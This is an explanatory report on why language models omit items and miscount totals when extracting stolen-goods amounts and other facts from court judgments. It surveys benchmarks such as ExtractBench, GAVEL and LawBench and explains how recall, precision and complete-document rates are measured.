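An item on the page can be missing from the text the model receives. The output then looks the same as if the model had read the item and left it out, so finding the cause requires checking both the input text and the output.

### Scans, handwriting and tables

The earliest losses happen when software converts a document to text. In *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs*, Shastri, Jain and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the files of 105 eviction cases from Massachusetts. The model correctly identified how the case had ended 94.9% of the time, probably because most files held a typed document such as a notice of dismissal. Most of its errors came from files without such a document, where the outcome might be handwritten on the court's docket sheet.

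Accuracy was only 68.8% on whether the court had issued an execution, the order that lets officers remove a tenant. That decision is often handwritten in a margin. But the question also requires some knowledge of eviction procedure, so handwriting doesn't fully explain the low accuracy.

Models can also miss items that appear only in pictures. For *HUGO-CS*, a materials science dataset, a language model found 69 of 80 experiments in a sample of articles, a recall of 86.25%. *HUGO-CS* (2026) reports that many of the missed experiments appeared only in figures, which the text software could not read. Such software would also miss a photographed list of stolen goods.

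Some newer systems have largely overcome the difficulty with scanned pages. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including legal filings. They work for the software company LlamaIndex, whose own product came first, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, scored an F1 of 93.4% on scanned pages and 93.6% overall. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash still did worse on scans, scoring 71.1% compared with 79.8% overall.

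The software can also extract a table incorrectly even when it reads every character correctly. It may assign amounts to the wrong column when a heading spans two columns, or lose the second half of a table that continues on the next page. On tables that crossed pages, Codex scored 89.4% and Gemini 73.6%, each a few points below its overall score.

### Length limits, retrieval and splitting

A length limit does less harm when the software rejects a document than when it trims one, because an empty result is obviously incomplete. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated test with the same name, gave six models ten credit agreements averaging 137 pages. Two Claude models from Anthropic returned nothing because the company's interface accepted PDFs of at most 100 pages. Trimming gives no warning, and it may have removed the ends of judgments in the LexPro-1.0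 tests.

Some items are lost in retrieval, before the model reads the text, and the model then overlooks others. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) measures the two losses separately. In one set-up, the software retrieved 83.5% of the correct answers to a set of medical questions. The model then returned 136 (57.4%) of the 237 answers in the text it received. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all correct answers that reached the user, 47.9%. A better model could recover only the answers that were retrieved but overlooked.

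Giving the model the whole text avoids the retrieval loss if the text fits. *SagaScale* (2026) compared this with retrieval on questions about full-length novels. The Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-4.1, which accept about a million tokens, gave better answers when they read the whole book than when they used the best retrieval method.

Splitting a document into pieces can separate an object from its value. In the invented theft, the cut could fall between "a power bank" and "worth 130 yuan". Letting each piece repeat the end of the one before would keep them together, but the power bank might then appear in two pieces, and the total would rise to 2,230 yuan unless the software removed the duplicate. There is less direct evidence for this cause than for the others, and the closest measurement is the lower scores on tables that cross pages.

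### Long inputs and scattered items

Models also miss items in text that reaches them intact. *ATOM* (2025) joined paragraphs into increasingly long inputs and measured the share of facts that five models extracted. The share generally fell as the text grew, though Claude Sonnet 4 still did well on simple facts. Keeping the share above 80% required passages of under 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words.

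One likely reason is that a model divides a fixed total weight among all the earlier word fragments when it chooses each new one. In a longer text, each detail gets a smaller weight on average, though training teaches models to concentrate the weight where it is useful.

Length matters much less when everything the model needs is in one place. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured how widely the relevant passages were spread:

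dispersion = irrelevant text between the first and last relevant passages / all irrelevant text

Suppose a judgment has 10,000 tokens and the five stolen items take up 100 of them. If all five are in one paragraph of 200 tokens, the dispersion is 100/9,900, or about 0.01. If they are spread over 8,000 tokens, the dispersion is 7,900/9,900, or about 0.80.

As the texts got longer, all four models did much worse on questions with widely spread evidence, while scores on questions with concentrated evidence stayed fairly stable. Averaged over all questions, the differences were small. Scores were about 1.1 percentage points lower when the evidence was fairly spread out than when it was fairly concentrated, and about 1.7 points lower for fairly long texts than for fairly short ones. These scores measure question answering, so they don't directly give the share of listed items a model would miss.

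The results suggest that an older weakness is now less severe. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models had trouble using facts in the middle of a long text. Current models are better at using a fact that appears in one place, but they still have difficulty when a case file mentions one stolen item in each of several witness statements.

*Oolong* (2025) measures the harder kind of task, in which the model has to combine information from across the input. When the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 88% to 25%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 91% to 62%. Even the newer model lost almost a third of its score. The task involves both finding information and combining it, so these are not recall scores either.

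Some of the decline in other studies may come from how recall was measured. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) found lower recall on longer public comments to a government agency, but offers several possible explanations. One is that some human experts marked long stretches of text as relevant, so a model that quoted only the key sentence would appear to have missed the rest.

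### Lists that end too soon

A model writes a list one row at a time and can close it after any row. If it closes the list too early, the output is still valid. In Zhang and colleagues' scoring, a wrong value lowers both precision and recall, but a dropped row lowers only recall, so recall far below precision points to missing rows.

| System | Recall, up to 10 pages | Recall, 11–50 pages | Recall, over 50 pages | Precision, over 50 pages |
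|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.7% | 69.3% | 26.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 78.2% | 75.5% | 33.7% | 71.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 95.5% | 90.2% | 78.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.5% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 94.3% |

On the longest documents, most of what Gemini returned was correct, but it returned only about a quarter of what it should have, even though the instructions told it to include every visible row.

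Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which can write a small program to copy the rows of a table and then check the result. This ability probably explains much of their advantage on long documents, although they also run on stronger models. Claude Code's lower scores on medium-length documents probably have a different cause. It returned nothing for some very large forms, and each failure counted as zero.

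The length of the answer can matter more than the length of the document. In the tests by Ferguson and colleagues, the credit agreements averaged 137 pages but required about 16 list entries each. The four Gemini and GPT models got 81% to 87% of the fields right. A set of research papers averaged 42 pages but required about 310 list entries, mostly references, and the same models got 0% to 48% right. These figures count unusable output as wrong, so they include failures that a user would notice.

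The wording of the question can also shorten a list. One of the medical questions in *Is GraphRAG Needed?* asked which disease could be the cause of a problem. The answer key had 21 diseases, 18 of them in the text the model received, but the model returned only four, possibly because the question asked for one disease. A prosecutor who asks "what item did the defendant steal?" may get only one item for the same reason, even if the case documents list several.

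### Unfamiliar terms and fields with room for one value

A model can miss a legal event by failing to recognise it in ordinary courtroom speech. Shastri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo whether transcripts from 50 criminal trials in Mississippi contained a Batson challenge, an objection that the other side removed a potential juror because of race or sex. It was right 23.2% of the time, and 76.8% of the time when the prompt included two worked examples. The examples also showed the model what form the answer should take, so the gain may not come entirely from legal knowledge.

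Bendová and colleagues similarly found that a general description of the passage they wanted did not work well enough on Slovak judgments, so they told the model which markers to look for. Uncommon legal terms also occasionally led the model to make up text.

Items can be lost when the output format has only one field for something that occurs several times. If a case involves five stolen items but the form has a single "stolen item" field, the model has to choose one or put all five in that field. A program that expects one value may then reject the answer or keep only part of it. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) examined such failures in data extracted from company sustainability reports. At the best retrieval setting, 26.9% of responses were still incomplete by the simplest measure, including 5.9% that had the wrong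 structure and 5.8% that filled the fields with "not available".

Forcing the output to match a fixed format does not reliably solve the problem. When Ferguson and colleagues turned on the model providers' strict format settings, the share of usable outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected the more complicated formats. GPT-5's score on credit agreements dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%. But GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, so the setting can help a model get through a long list.

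### Gavel: 26 items from civil rights cases

The most detailed evidence on legal files comes from *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), which used American civil rights lawsuits with summaries written by legal experts, and a checklist of 26 items. The checklist covers basic facts such as the filing date, parties and judge, as well as legal claims, court rulings, related cases, settlements and any monitor the court appoints to check that its orders are followed. About 76% of the checklist entries contained more than one value, so *GAVEL* stored each entry as a list, with supporting text for every value.

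In the main test, 12 models wrote summaries of 100 cases, 20 at each of five lengths. The models came from the Gemini, Claude, GPT, Qwen and Gemma families, all from 2025. The instruction included definitions of the checklist items. The table shows recall for six of the models, measured against the experts' summaries.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
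| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.6% | 63.8% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6% | 57.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.1% | 54.8% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5% | 51.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2% | 39.7% | 24.1% |

Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points above recall, so they left out more than they got wrong. Case length was only part of the reason for the decline. As cases got longer, the experts' summaries grew from an average of 470 words to 1,339, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew only from 405 to 560, which left less room for the extra facts.

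The longest cases exceeded the input limits of several models, so Dou and colleagues cut text from the end of each document to make them fit. Settlements usually come late in a case, so the cuts may have removed some of them.

In a separate test on 40 cases, models extracted items directly from the documents. One method gave GPT-4.1 all the documents together and asked about each item separately. Another gave a smaller Qwen model the documents in order, in pieces of 16,000 tokens, and had it update a checklist as it read. The agent method used a separate agent for each item, each running the same Qwen model with tools to search the files and read selected parts.

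For a single fact, a matching answer scores 1, a partly matching one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. For a list, the score is F1. In the invented theft, a list that left out only the power bank would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, for a score of 0.89.

| Checklist item | Agents (Qwen) | All at once (GPT-4.1) | Piece by piece (Qwen) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filing date | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Judge's name | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
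| Parties | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Court rulings | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Factual basis | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Monitor's name | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Settlement terms | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Related cases | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Consolidated cases | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The lowest scores are hard to interpret. The 0.25 for monitors is an average over only two cases, because the experts' summaries recorded a monitor in only two of the 40. The agents' score of 0.00 for consolidated cases comes mostly from reporting them in ten lawsuits where the reference had none, though the agents also missed the two in the reference. Some of the extra ones may be in the documents, since experts don't include everything in a summary.

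Overall, GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 out of 100, the agents 43.5 and the piece-by-piece method 38.8. When GPT-5 extracted the checklist from the experts' summaries, it scored 72.2, and human annotators agreed with one another at 83.6. A score of 46.9 therefore doesn't mean the model missed 53% of the facts.

### Why single facts are easier than lists

A lawsuit has one filing date, which appears in predictable places, so a model can stop searching once it finds the date. To list the stolen items in a case, the model has to search to the end of the document, because finding four items doesn't show whether there is a fifth.

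Small error rates also build up. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives the example of a record with 20 fields, each with a 97% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The whole record then has a 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, chance of being right. At the same rate, the chance of getting all five items in the invented theft right would be 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

A November 2026 study of scientific papers, *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, found the same pattern with newer models. Precision and recall were usually close when the models filled in a single field, but recall often became the main problem when they had to assemble a set. In one such task, with all the papers supplied together, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94.8% and a recall of 86.9%.

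### What helps during extraction

Giving the model less text at a time can recover many missed items. On a harder task in the same November study, Gemma 4's recall rose from 49.6% when it received all the papers together to 71.2% when it received them one by one, but its precision fell from 69.7% to 65.6%.

Dou and colleagues report an even larger gain, with recall from piece-by-piece extraction 28.2 points higher than the average recall of the five best models' summaries. The comparison favors extraction because summaries, unlike checklists, have limited space. In the direct extraction test, the piece-by-piece method left an entry blank 15 times when the reference had a value, compared with 49 times for GPT-4.1. But it filled in an entry 188 times when the reference had none, compared with 107 times for GPT-4.1. That may be a good tradeoff for legal inspection, because reviewers can catch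 false items more easily than missing ones.

Asking about each item separately also seems to help. Dou and colleagues found this more accurate than asking GPT-4.1 for all 26 items together, though they don't say by how much. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a single request gave poor results on longer court judgments with several legal issues, so the team had the model list the issues and then asked about each one separately. As with *CoT-RAG*, this only works if the list of questions is complete.

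When Shastri and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for the names of the selected jurors, it was right 81.6% of the time, and a common error was to leave out some names. Adding two worked examples, which takes little effort, raised accuracy to 94.8%.

Another option is to have the model go over the same text again. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes software that shows the model what it has already found and asks only for what it missed. This takes one more request per passage. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tried up to four extraction requests followed by up to four checking requests, and found that the second request brought the largest gain.

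*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* calculates that attempting each of the 20 fields twice would raise the chance of a fully correct record from 54% to 98%. This assumes that the attempts fail independently and that the software can identify the correct one, but if a scan is illegible, both attempts will probably fail.

Two other remedies have less evidence. One is to ask the model for a count before the list, as LexPro-1.0 did for robbery incidents. If the model counts five stolen items and then lists four, the software can flag the mismatch, but a wrong count of four would make the short list look complete. The other remedy is to require one row per item, with its amount and the supporting text. This avoids limiting the model to a field that holds only one value, but the model can still stop before the last row.

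More elaborate methods can also perform worse than simple ones. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) tested six models on 90 papers about growing crops together. For every model, a single direct request scored higher than a staged workflow or a team of agents. Part of the difference came from runs that returned nothing, which counted as omissions. On papers where all three methods produced a result, the workflow was slightly better for one model and the agents for another, but neither helped consistently.

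Extra passes also add little on simple fields. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) reports recall for the composition of materials of 99.3% with a single pass and 99.6% to 99.8% with several stages. If a judgment lists five stolen items in one clear paragraph, a direct request for one row per item may work as well as a complicated system. Extra passes are more likely to help when the items are spread across a long file.

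## Why do totals come out wrong?

A missed item makes a total too low, but a model can also find every item in a judgment and still report the wrong sum. A correct total depends on four decisions: which items exist, which of them count in law, what each one is worth, and what they add up to. As a formula:

total = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of items, *v* is the value of an item, and *c* is 1 if the item counts towards the total and 0 if it doesn't. In the invented theft, all five items count, so the total is 860 + 540 + 380 + 190 + 130 = 2,100 yuan.

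### How each decision can fail

| Error | Decision that failed | Correct total (yuan) | Reported total (yuan) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Power bank missed | Which items exist | 2,100 | 1,970 |
| Phone counted twice | Which items exist | 2,100 | 2,960 |
| Jacket counted although the court rejected it | Which items count | 1,910 | 2,100 |
| Bicycle's value read as 450 instead of 540 | What each is worth | 2,100 | 2,010 |
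| Slip in addition | What they add up to | 2,100 | 2,000 |

If a case file contains both a judgment and a valuation report, a model can count the same item twice. For example, when both documents list a mobile phone worth 860 yuan, the model may treat the two mentions as two phones and add both to the total. A model that removes duplicates may make the opposite mistake and count identical phones stolen from two people as one.

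The jacket doesn't count toward the total because the court finds too little evidence that the thief took it. The correct total is then 1,910 yuan, so a model that adds up all five values is wrong even though it extracts every number correctly.

A wrong value can come from misreading a digit or from choosing the wrong one of two figures in the file, such as what the owner paid for a bicycle and what it was worth when it was stolen. Units can also cause errors. Chinese documents often give larger sums in units of 10,000 yuan (万元), so "1.2万元" means 12,000 yuan, but a program that reads only the digits would add 1.2 to the total.

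The addition error comes from carrying 2 instead of 3 from the tens column. The resulting total of 2,000 yuan still just meets the threshold for a crime in the example. Only the missed power bank and the rejected jacket bring the reported total below that threshold.

Two errors can also cancel. In the version of the case where the tenant let the thief in to repair a tap, suppose the judgment mentions that the tenant paid 570 yuan for the repair. A model that misses the watch (380) and the jacket (190) but adds the repair bill reports 2,100 yuan:

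860 + 540 + 130 + 570 = 2,100

The total is right, but the list beneath it has three mistakes. A tenant who used the list to claim compensation would get nothing for the watch or the jacket. If a reviewer removed the repair bill without fixing the other two mistakes, the total would fall to 1,530 yuan, which is wrong.

### Amounts that a court rejects

The legal decision is the hardest of the four to see from the numbers alone. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe software that helps people without legal training read Chinese judgments. To test its users, they wrote questions and answer keys about three theft cases. One key explains how a court dealt with two disputed amounts.

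Prosecutors alleged that a defendant, R, had stolen 4,000 yuan in cash and 50 jin (25 kilograms) of dried mutton, among other things. An appraisal put the mutton at 1,150 yuan. The court left out the cash because no evidence supported it. It accepted that R had taken mutton, but nothing corroborated the weight used in the appraisal, so it valued the meat at its resale price of 400 yuan instead.

| Item | Prosecution's figure (yuan) | Court's figure (yuan) |
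|---|---:|---:|
| Cash | 4,000 | 0 |
| Dried mutton | 1,150 | 400 |
| Both | 5,150 | 400 |

In the formula, only *c* changes for the cash, from 1 to 0, and only *v* changes for the mutton, from 1,150 to 400. A model that takes both figures from the prosecution's account overstates the total for these two items by 4,750 yuan. A model that correctly drops the cash but adds both the appraisal and the resale price counts the same meat twice and gets 1,550 yuan.

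Careful arithmetic would not prevent either mistake. The model has to track what happened to each figure between the accusation and the court's findings, much as in the Haikou burglary, where the trial court left out 300,000 yuan in cash.

Another case in *JudgmentLens* concerns stolen cable. The court excluded the price appraisal because the cable's model and source were unclear, it was uncertain which object the appraisers had examined, and the valuation's reference date had no support. The accusers also withdrew one alleged theft, dated 6 July 2025, which left four incidents. A model that adds every priced incident in the file could include a theft that the court never ruled on.

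Chen and colleagues' software displays evidence in a table that records what each piece was meant to prove, whether the court accepted it and why, and how it affected the ruling. A list of items to be totaled could likewise record whether each amount is an allegation or a finding, which a prosecutor can't tell from an entry like "4,000 yuan, cash".

### Fines, compensation, returned goods and accomplices

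A single judgment can have several correct totals, depending on the question. One defendant in the cable case had to pay a 3,000-yuan fine and give up 8,400 yuan in illegal proceeds, which was to go back to the victim organisation. The answer key gives the total as 11,400 yuan. That is how much the defendant must pay, but not how much the defendants stole or how much compensation the victim is due.

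In the LexPro-1.0 tests, a model mistakenly entered a 20,000-yuan fine as compensation. Instructions can also be ambiguous. In a theft case, "extract the total amount" could mean the value of the goods, the money the thieves made, the sum they must repay or the fine. Asking for each amount in a separate field removes the ambiguity.

Returned goods raise a similar problem. In the third *JudgmentLens* case, the victims got the stolen items back and both defendants had paid their fines, but each had received a one-year prison sentence. Returning stolen goods usually reduces what the thief owes and may persuade a court to be lenient, but it doesn't change the amount stolen. If the police return the phone in the invented theft, the amount stolen is still 2,100 yuan and the outstanding loss is 1,240. The rules can differ for other crimes, so the instruction needs to specify which figure the reviewer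 wants.

With accomplices, the value of *c* can also depend on the defendant. The mutton thief R had a partner, L, who stood lookout during two of the burglaries. They took a folding bed, dried beef and the whole foreleg of a cow in one, and three sheepskin robes in the other. L's total should cover those two thefts, while R's should also cover the proven thefts R committed without L. A model that returns one total for the whole judgment is therefore likely to be wrong for at least one defendant.

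Courts usually hold each participant in a joint theft responsible for the full amount stolen, whatever share that person kept. If the thief in the flat had a lookout, each would normally be held responsible for 2,100 yuan, not 1,050. The case total would still be 2,100 yuan, but a program that added the two defendants' totals would report 4,200.

### Marking the numbers that count

Researchers worked on this problem before general-purpose chatbots were common. In *Exploiting Contrastive Learning and Numerical Evidence for Confusing Legal Judgment Prediction*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2022) built a small specialised model using data from the crime-amount task in a 2021 Chinese legal AI competition. They wanted to predict prison terms, which for crimes like theft depend partly on the total. The numbers that make up the total are scattered through the description of the facts, among unrelated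 numbers.

Their solution was to have the model mark each number that belongs to the total and have a program add the marked numbers. They reasoned that recognising the right numbers is easier than producing the sum directly. In the formula, the model decides every *c* and copies each *v* from the text.

Training the model was difficult because the competition data gave the correct total for each case but didn't show which numbers made it up, and paying people to mark thousands of documents would have been expensive. Gan and colleagues instead used a knapsack algorithm, which searches for sentences whose amounts add up exactly to the known total, then marks the numbers in those sentences.

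For the invented theft, assume that each item is in its own sentence and that the repair bill comes last. The algorithm starts with a target of 2,100 and works through the text:

| Amount tried (yuan) | Still to find (yuan) |
|---:|---:|
| 860 | 1,240 |
| 540 | 700 |
| 380 | 320 |
| 190 | 130 |
| 130 | 0 |

It reaches zero after the power bank, so it marks all five stolen items and leaves the repair bill unmarked, which is correct.

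If the judgment mentions the repair first, the result changes. The algorithm subtracts 570, which leaves 1,530, then subtracts the phone (670 left) and the bicycle (130 left). The watch and the jacket are now too large, but the power bank fits exactly. The search stops with the repair bill marked as stolen property and the watch and jacket marked as irrelevant. These errors cancel out, as before, so the sum is again 2,100 and the algorithm doesn't detect them. The model is then trained on a false example.

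In a real example from the paper, a man stole a phone worth 900 yuan and a wallet containing 2,600 yuan in cash from a sleeping person. He later returned the phone and 2,000 yuan. The algorithm marks 900 and 2,600, which add up to the recorded total of 3,500.

Gan and colleagues list as a limitation that their method cannot subtract returned property, which they think it should. Subtracting it in this case would leave only 600 yuan, but their own correct record has 3,500. The larger total seems better, since the man had already taken everything when he gave some of it back.

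Another example has two stolen electric tricycles, worth 5,600 and 4,800, and a failed attempt to steal a battery. The extracted total of 10,400 covers only the tricycles. The text gives no value for the battery, so the example doesn't show whether the model distinguishes attempts, which may need separate treatment, from completed thefts. The total did improve the prediction of the sentence. Without it, another model predicted a term of under six months, while the combined system correctly predicted nine to twelve months.

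The number-marking model was 87.5% accurate on the competition's test set of 500 cases. Gan and colleagues mention this figure only briefly and don't say whether it is the share of correct totals or of correctly marked numbers. A high share of correctly marked numbers would be easier to achieve, because one wrong mark is enough to make a total wrong.

### LawBench's damages task

LawBench, a set of 20 tests of Chinese legal skills, also uses the competition data. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared 51 models on it. In Task 3-7, criminal damages calculation, the model reads a description of the facts and gives the total amount involved in the crimes. The instructions are to calculate carefully but write down only the final figure. The task is meant to test whether a model can both identify which amounts count and add them.

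In the printed example, a man on a motorcycle stole 26 chickens from three owners in a village in Guangxi. The text gives no price for individual birds, only an official valuation of 2,094 yuan for all of them. That valuation is the correct answer, so the model can copy it without finding individual amounts or adding them up. A score on this task therefore mixes copying with calculation.

The scoring is also lenient. The software collects every number in the model's answer and accepts the answer if any of them matches the correct total. Fei and colleagues did this because models often wrote out the whole calculation despite the instruction. But a model would still get full marks if it found the correct total of 2,094, then wrongly subtracted the value of some recovered chickens and gave a lower final amount.

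Fei, Zhang and colleagues later tested more models on the same task, including their own legal model (*InternLM-Law*, 2024). The table combines results from the two papers. "One example" means the instruction included a solved case.

| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| InternLM-Law-7B | 66.0% | 64.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.2% | 66.4% |
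| InternLM2-7B | 55.4% | 56.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| ChatLaw-13B | 41.4% | 42.0% |

Model size made a large difference. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored more than 30 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter one. Legal training helped less. InternLM-Law, a version of InternLM2-7B whose training included 20,000 examples of this task, scored about 11 points higher than InternLM2-7B. It beat GPT-4 on 13 of the 20 LawBench tasks but not on this one. ChatLaw, another legal model, did no better than a small general-purpose model.

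Gan and colleagues' much smaller system may have done better than GPT-4 on data from the same competition, if its 87.5% score refers to totals. The test cases and scoring may differ, so this isn't a proper comparison. A better result would make sense because their system was trained on thousands of examples and didn't have to add anything up internally.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

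The LawBench scores are for models from 2023 and early 2024, which are far weaker than current ones. A leading model in 2026 can easily add five three-digit numbers. The task texts are also short, apparently about 460 characters on average, and newer systems find most items in short documents. Much of the 22% that GPT-4 got wrong is probably easy for current models, but some of it will have involved legal choices like those about the mutton and the cash. The 2025 Chinese benchmark of legal mathematics supports the same conclusion.

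On the *Oolong* test, Gemini 3 Pro lost less than half as many points as Gemini 2.5 Pro when inputs got longer, but the loss was still large enough to matter to a prosecutor whose case has dozens of thefts spread over hundreds of pages. The test doesn't use sums of money from criminal files, so it shows that models are improving but not how often they would get the total value of stolen goods wrong.

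### Three ways to get the sum

The simplest method is to ask the model for the total and let it do the addition in its answer, as LawBench does. The output is a single figure, so a reviewer who doubts it has to recalculate it from the judgment.

A model can instead write out the running totals: 860, 1,400, 1,780, 1,970 and 2,100. This makes each addition easier, because the model only has to add the next value to the last total, and it lets a reviewer see where a mistake entered. But more steps also give the model more chances to go wrong, as when a DeepSeek model recalculated the total for a robbery even though the text already gave it as 9,999 yuan.

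The third method is for the model to list the items and for ordinary code to add them. *CoT-RAG* cites a 2023 comparison by Lyu and colleagues on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. On average, models got 46.6% right when they reasoned in words and 64.2% when they wrote their steps in a form such as Python code and a separate program ran them. Better addition may not explain the whole gain, because writing code also forces a model to define each quantity before using it. Current models do much better on such problems, so the gap is probably smaller now.

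There is also some evidence from legal totals. Fei and colleagues asked InternLM-Law to write a program for LawBench's damages task, although its training data contained no examples of this. They report that this was more accurate than answering directly, but not by how much.

In their example, a thief takes 1,400 yuan in cash and an iPhone worth 1,300 yuan from a hotel room. The model's program stores the two amounts and adds them. But the last line, as printed, has "pirnt" instead of "print", so the program would stop with an error before displaying the total of 2,700 yuan. That error would at least be obvious, unlike a wrong total. The misspelling may have been introduced when the team prepared the paper, but it illustrates a drawback of having a model write new code for every case.

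A safer arrangement is to write and test the adding program once, then have the model supply only the item list. For the theft in the flat, with the valuation report and the repair bill in the file, the list might look like this:

| Item | Value (yuan) | Place in the file | Counts? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 860 | Judgment, findings of fact | Yes |
| Mobile phone | 860 | Valuation report | No, same phone |
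| Bicycle | 540 | Judgment, findings of fact | Yes |
| Watch | 380 | Judgment, findings of fact | Yes |
| Jacket | 190 | Judgment, findings of fact | Yes |
| Power bank | 130 | Judgment, findings of fact | Yes |
| Tap repair | 570 | Judgment, background | No, not stolen |

The program adds the rows marked "yes" and gets 2,100. The rows marked "no" are worth keeping because they show a reviewer that the model found these amounts and why it left them out. The list also makes recalculation easy. If an appeal court rejects the evidence about the jacket, someone can change one entry and the total becomes 1,910. With several defendants, the list needs a "counts" column for each of them.

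### What code cannot repair

Adding the amounts with code prevents addition errors, which are the smallest of the four problems for a current model. If the model leaves a power bank off the list, the program can't include it in the total. If the model marks both phone rows "yes", the program will return the same wrong total, 2,960 yuan, every time. If the model enters the mutton at 1,150 yuan instead of 400, the program will use the wrong figure because it can't check which one the court accepted.

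Simple rules can catch some errors. A program can flag two rows with the same description and value, or reject a negative amount or a value without a unit. But when it flags the two phone rows, someone still has to check whether the thief took one phone or two.

A total from a program may look more reliable than one from a model, even though both rest on the same list. A lawyer who hears that "the software calculated it" may check the sum but not the judgments behind it. Since the program's sum no longer needs checking, the time is better spent on the rows and the "counts" column.

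### When to trust a stated total

Many judgments contain a total already. Whether to copy it depends on who wrote it and what the reviewer wants to know.

To report what the court decided, the model should copy the total from the court's findings. Unlike a recalculated total, that figure has legal effect even if the court added wrongly. It may also be the only figure available, as with the 26 chickens.

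Totals elsewhere in the file are less reliable. An indictment contains what prosecutors allege, a valuation report covers only what the police sent to the appraisers, and a victim's statement may include items that nobody could prove. In the mutton case, the prosecution's total would have included 4,000 yuan that the court left out. A model should record where it found a stated total, and use the court's if there are several. If an appeal court changed the amount, the model should use that figure instead of the trial court's.

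A system must recalculate the total when the document gives only separate amounts. It must also recalculate in legal inspection, where a prosecutor checks whether the court made a mistake, because copying the court's total would not reveal an addition error.

When the judgment states a total and another can be computed from the extracted items, the output should keep the two in separate fields. Suppose the judgment gives 2,100 yuan and the model's list adds up to 1,970. A reviewer can search the judgment for the difference, 130, and find the power bank that the model missed. If the model had missed two items, the difference would match neither item's value, but the reviewer would still know that something needs explaining.

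A model's list may be right even when it doesn't add up to the stated total. The court may have made the error, included goods without giving each a value, or left out an amount for reasons it explains several pages later. A wrong list can also match the total. Replacing the watch and the jacket with the repair bill, for example, still gives 2,100. Such coincidences are probably rare when a file contains only a few amounts, but they become more likely as the number of amounts grows, because more combinations can produce the same sum. A model that has seen the stated total may also adjust its list until the two agree. A match would be more convincing if the model listed the items first, from a copy of the text with the total removed.

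## How is the error rate measured?

Comparing an item list with a stated total can expose an extraction mistake in a single judgment. To measure how often a system makes such mistakes, a tester needs a set of documents and an answer key that records what each document contains. The tester runs the system on the documents and counts the differences between its output and the key.

### Recall, precision and F1

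Three scores are standard for lists of items:

recall = correct items in the output / all items in the answer key

precision = correct items in the output / all items in the output

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the invented theft, the key has five items. Here are the scores for an output that lacks the power bank, and for one that has all five items plus a camera the thief never took:

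| Output | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power bank missed | 4/5 = 80% | 4/4 = 100% | 89% |
| Camera added | 5/5 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% | 91% |

The F1 scores are almost the same because F1 weights recall and precision equally. F1 is useful for comparing systems, but reviewers notice false items more easily than missed ones, so someone choosing a tool for legal inspection needs to see recall separately.

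The scores also depend on what the tester accepts as a match. If the output lists the power bank at 310 yuan instead of 130, a tester who requires both the name and the amount to match counts one missed item and one false item, so recall and precision are both 80%. If the tester compares only the names, both are 100%.

The error rate also depends on how results from different judgments are combined. Suppose a test has two judgments, the five-item theft with one item missed and a fraud with 95 items, all found. Pooling the items gives a recall of 99/100, or 99%. Averaging the recall of the two judgments (80% and 100%) gives 90%. The pooled figure mostly reflects the longer judgment, so a system that does badly on short judgments could still get a high pooled score.

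### From items to whole documents

A prosecutor usually works on one case at a time and wants to know whether the list for that case is complete. This calls for a different score:

complete-document rate = documents with no missed item / all documents

If the test contains only the five-item theft case and the model leaves out the power bank, recall is 80% and the complete-document rate is 0%.

Even with high recall, a model can miss at least one item in many documents, because the chance of a miss grows with the number of items. If recall is 98% and misses are independent, the model will extract every item from only about 67% (0.98²⁰) of judgments with 20 items. To extract every item from 95% of such judgments, it would need recall of about 99.7%.

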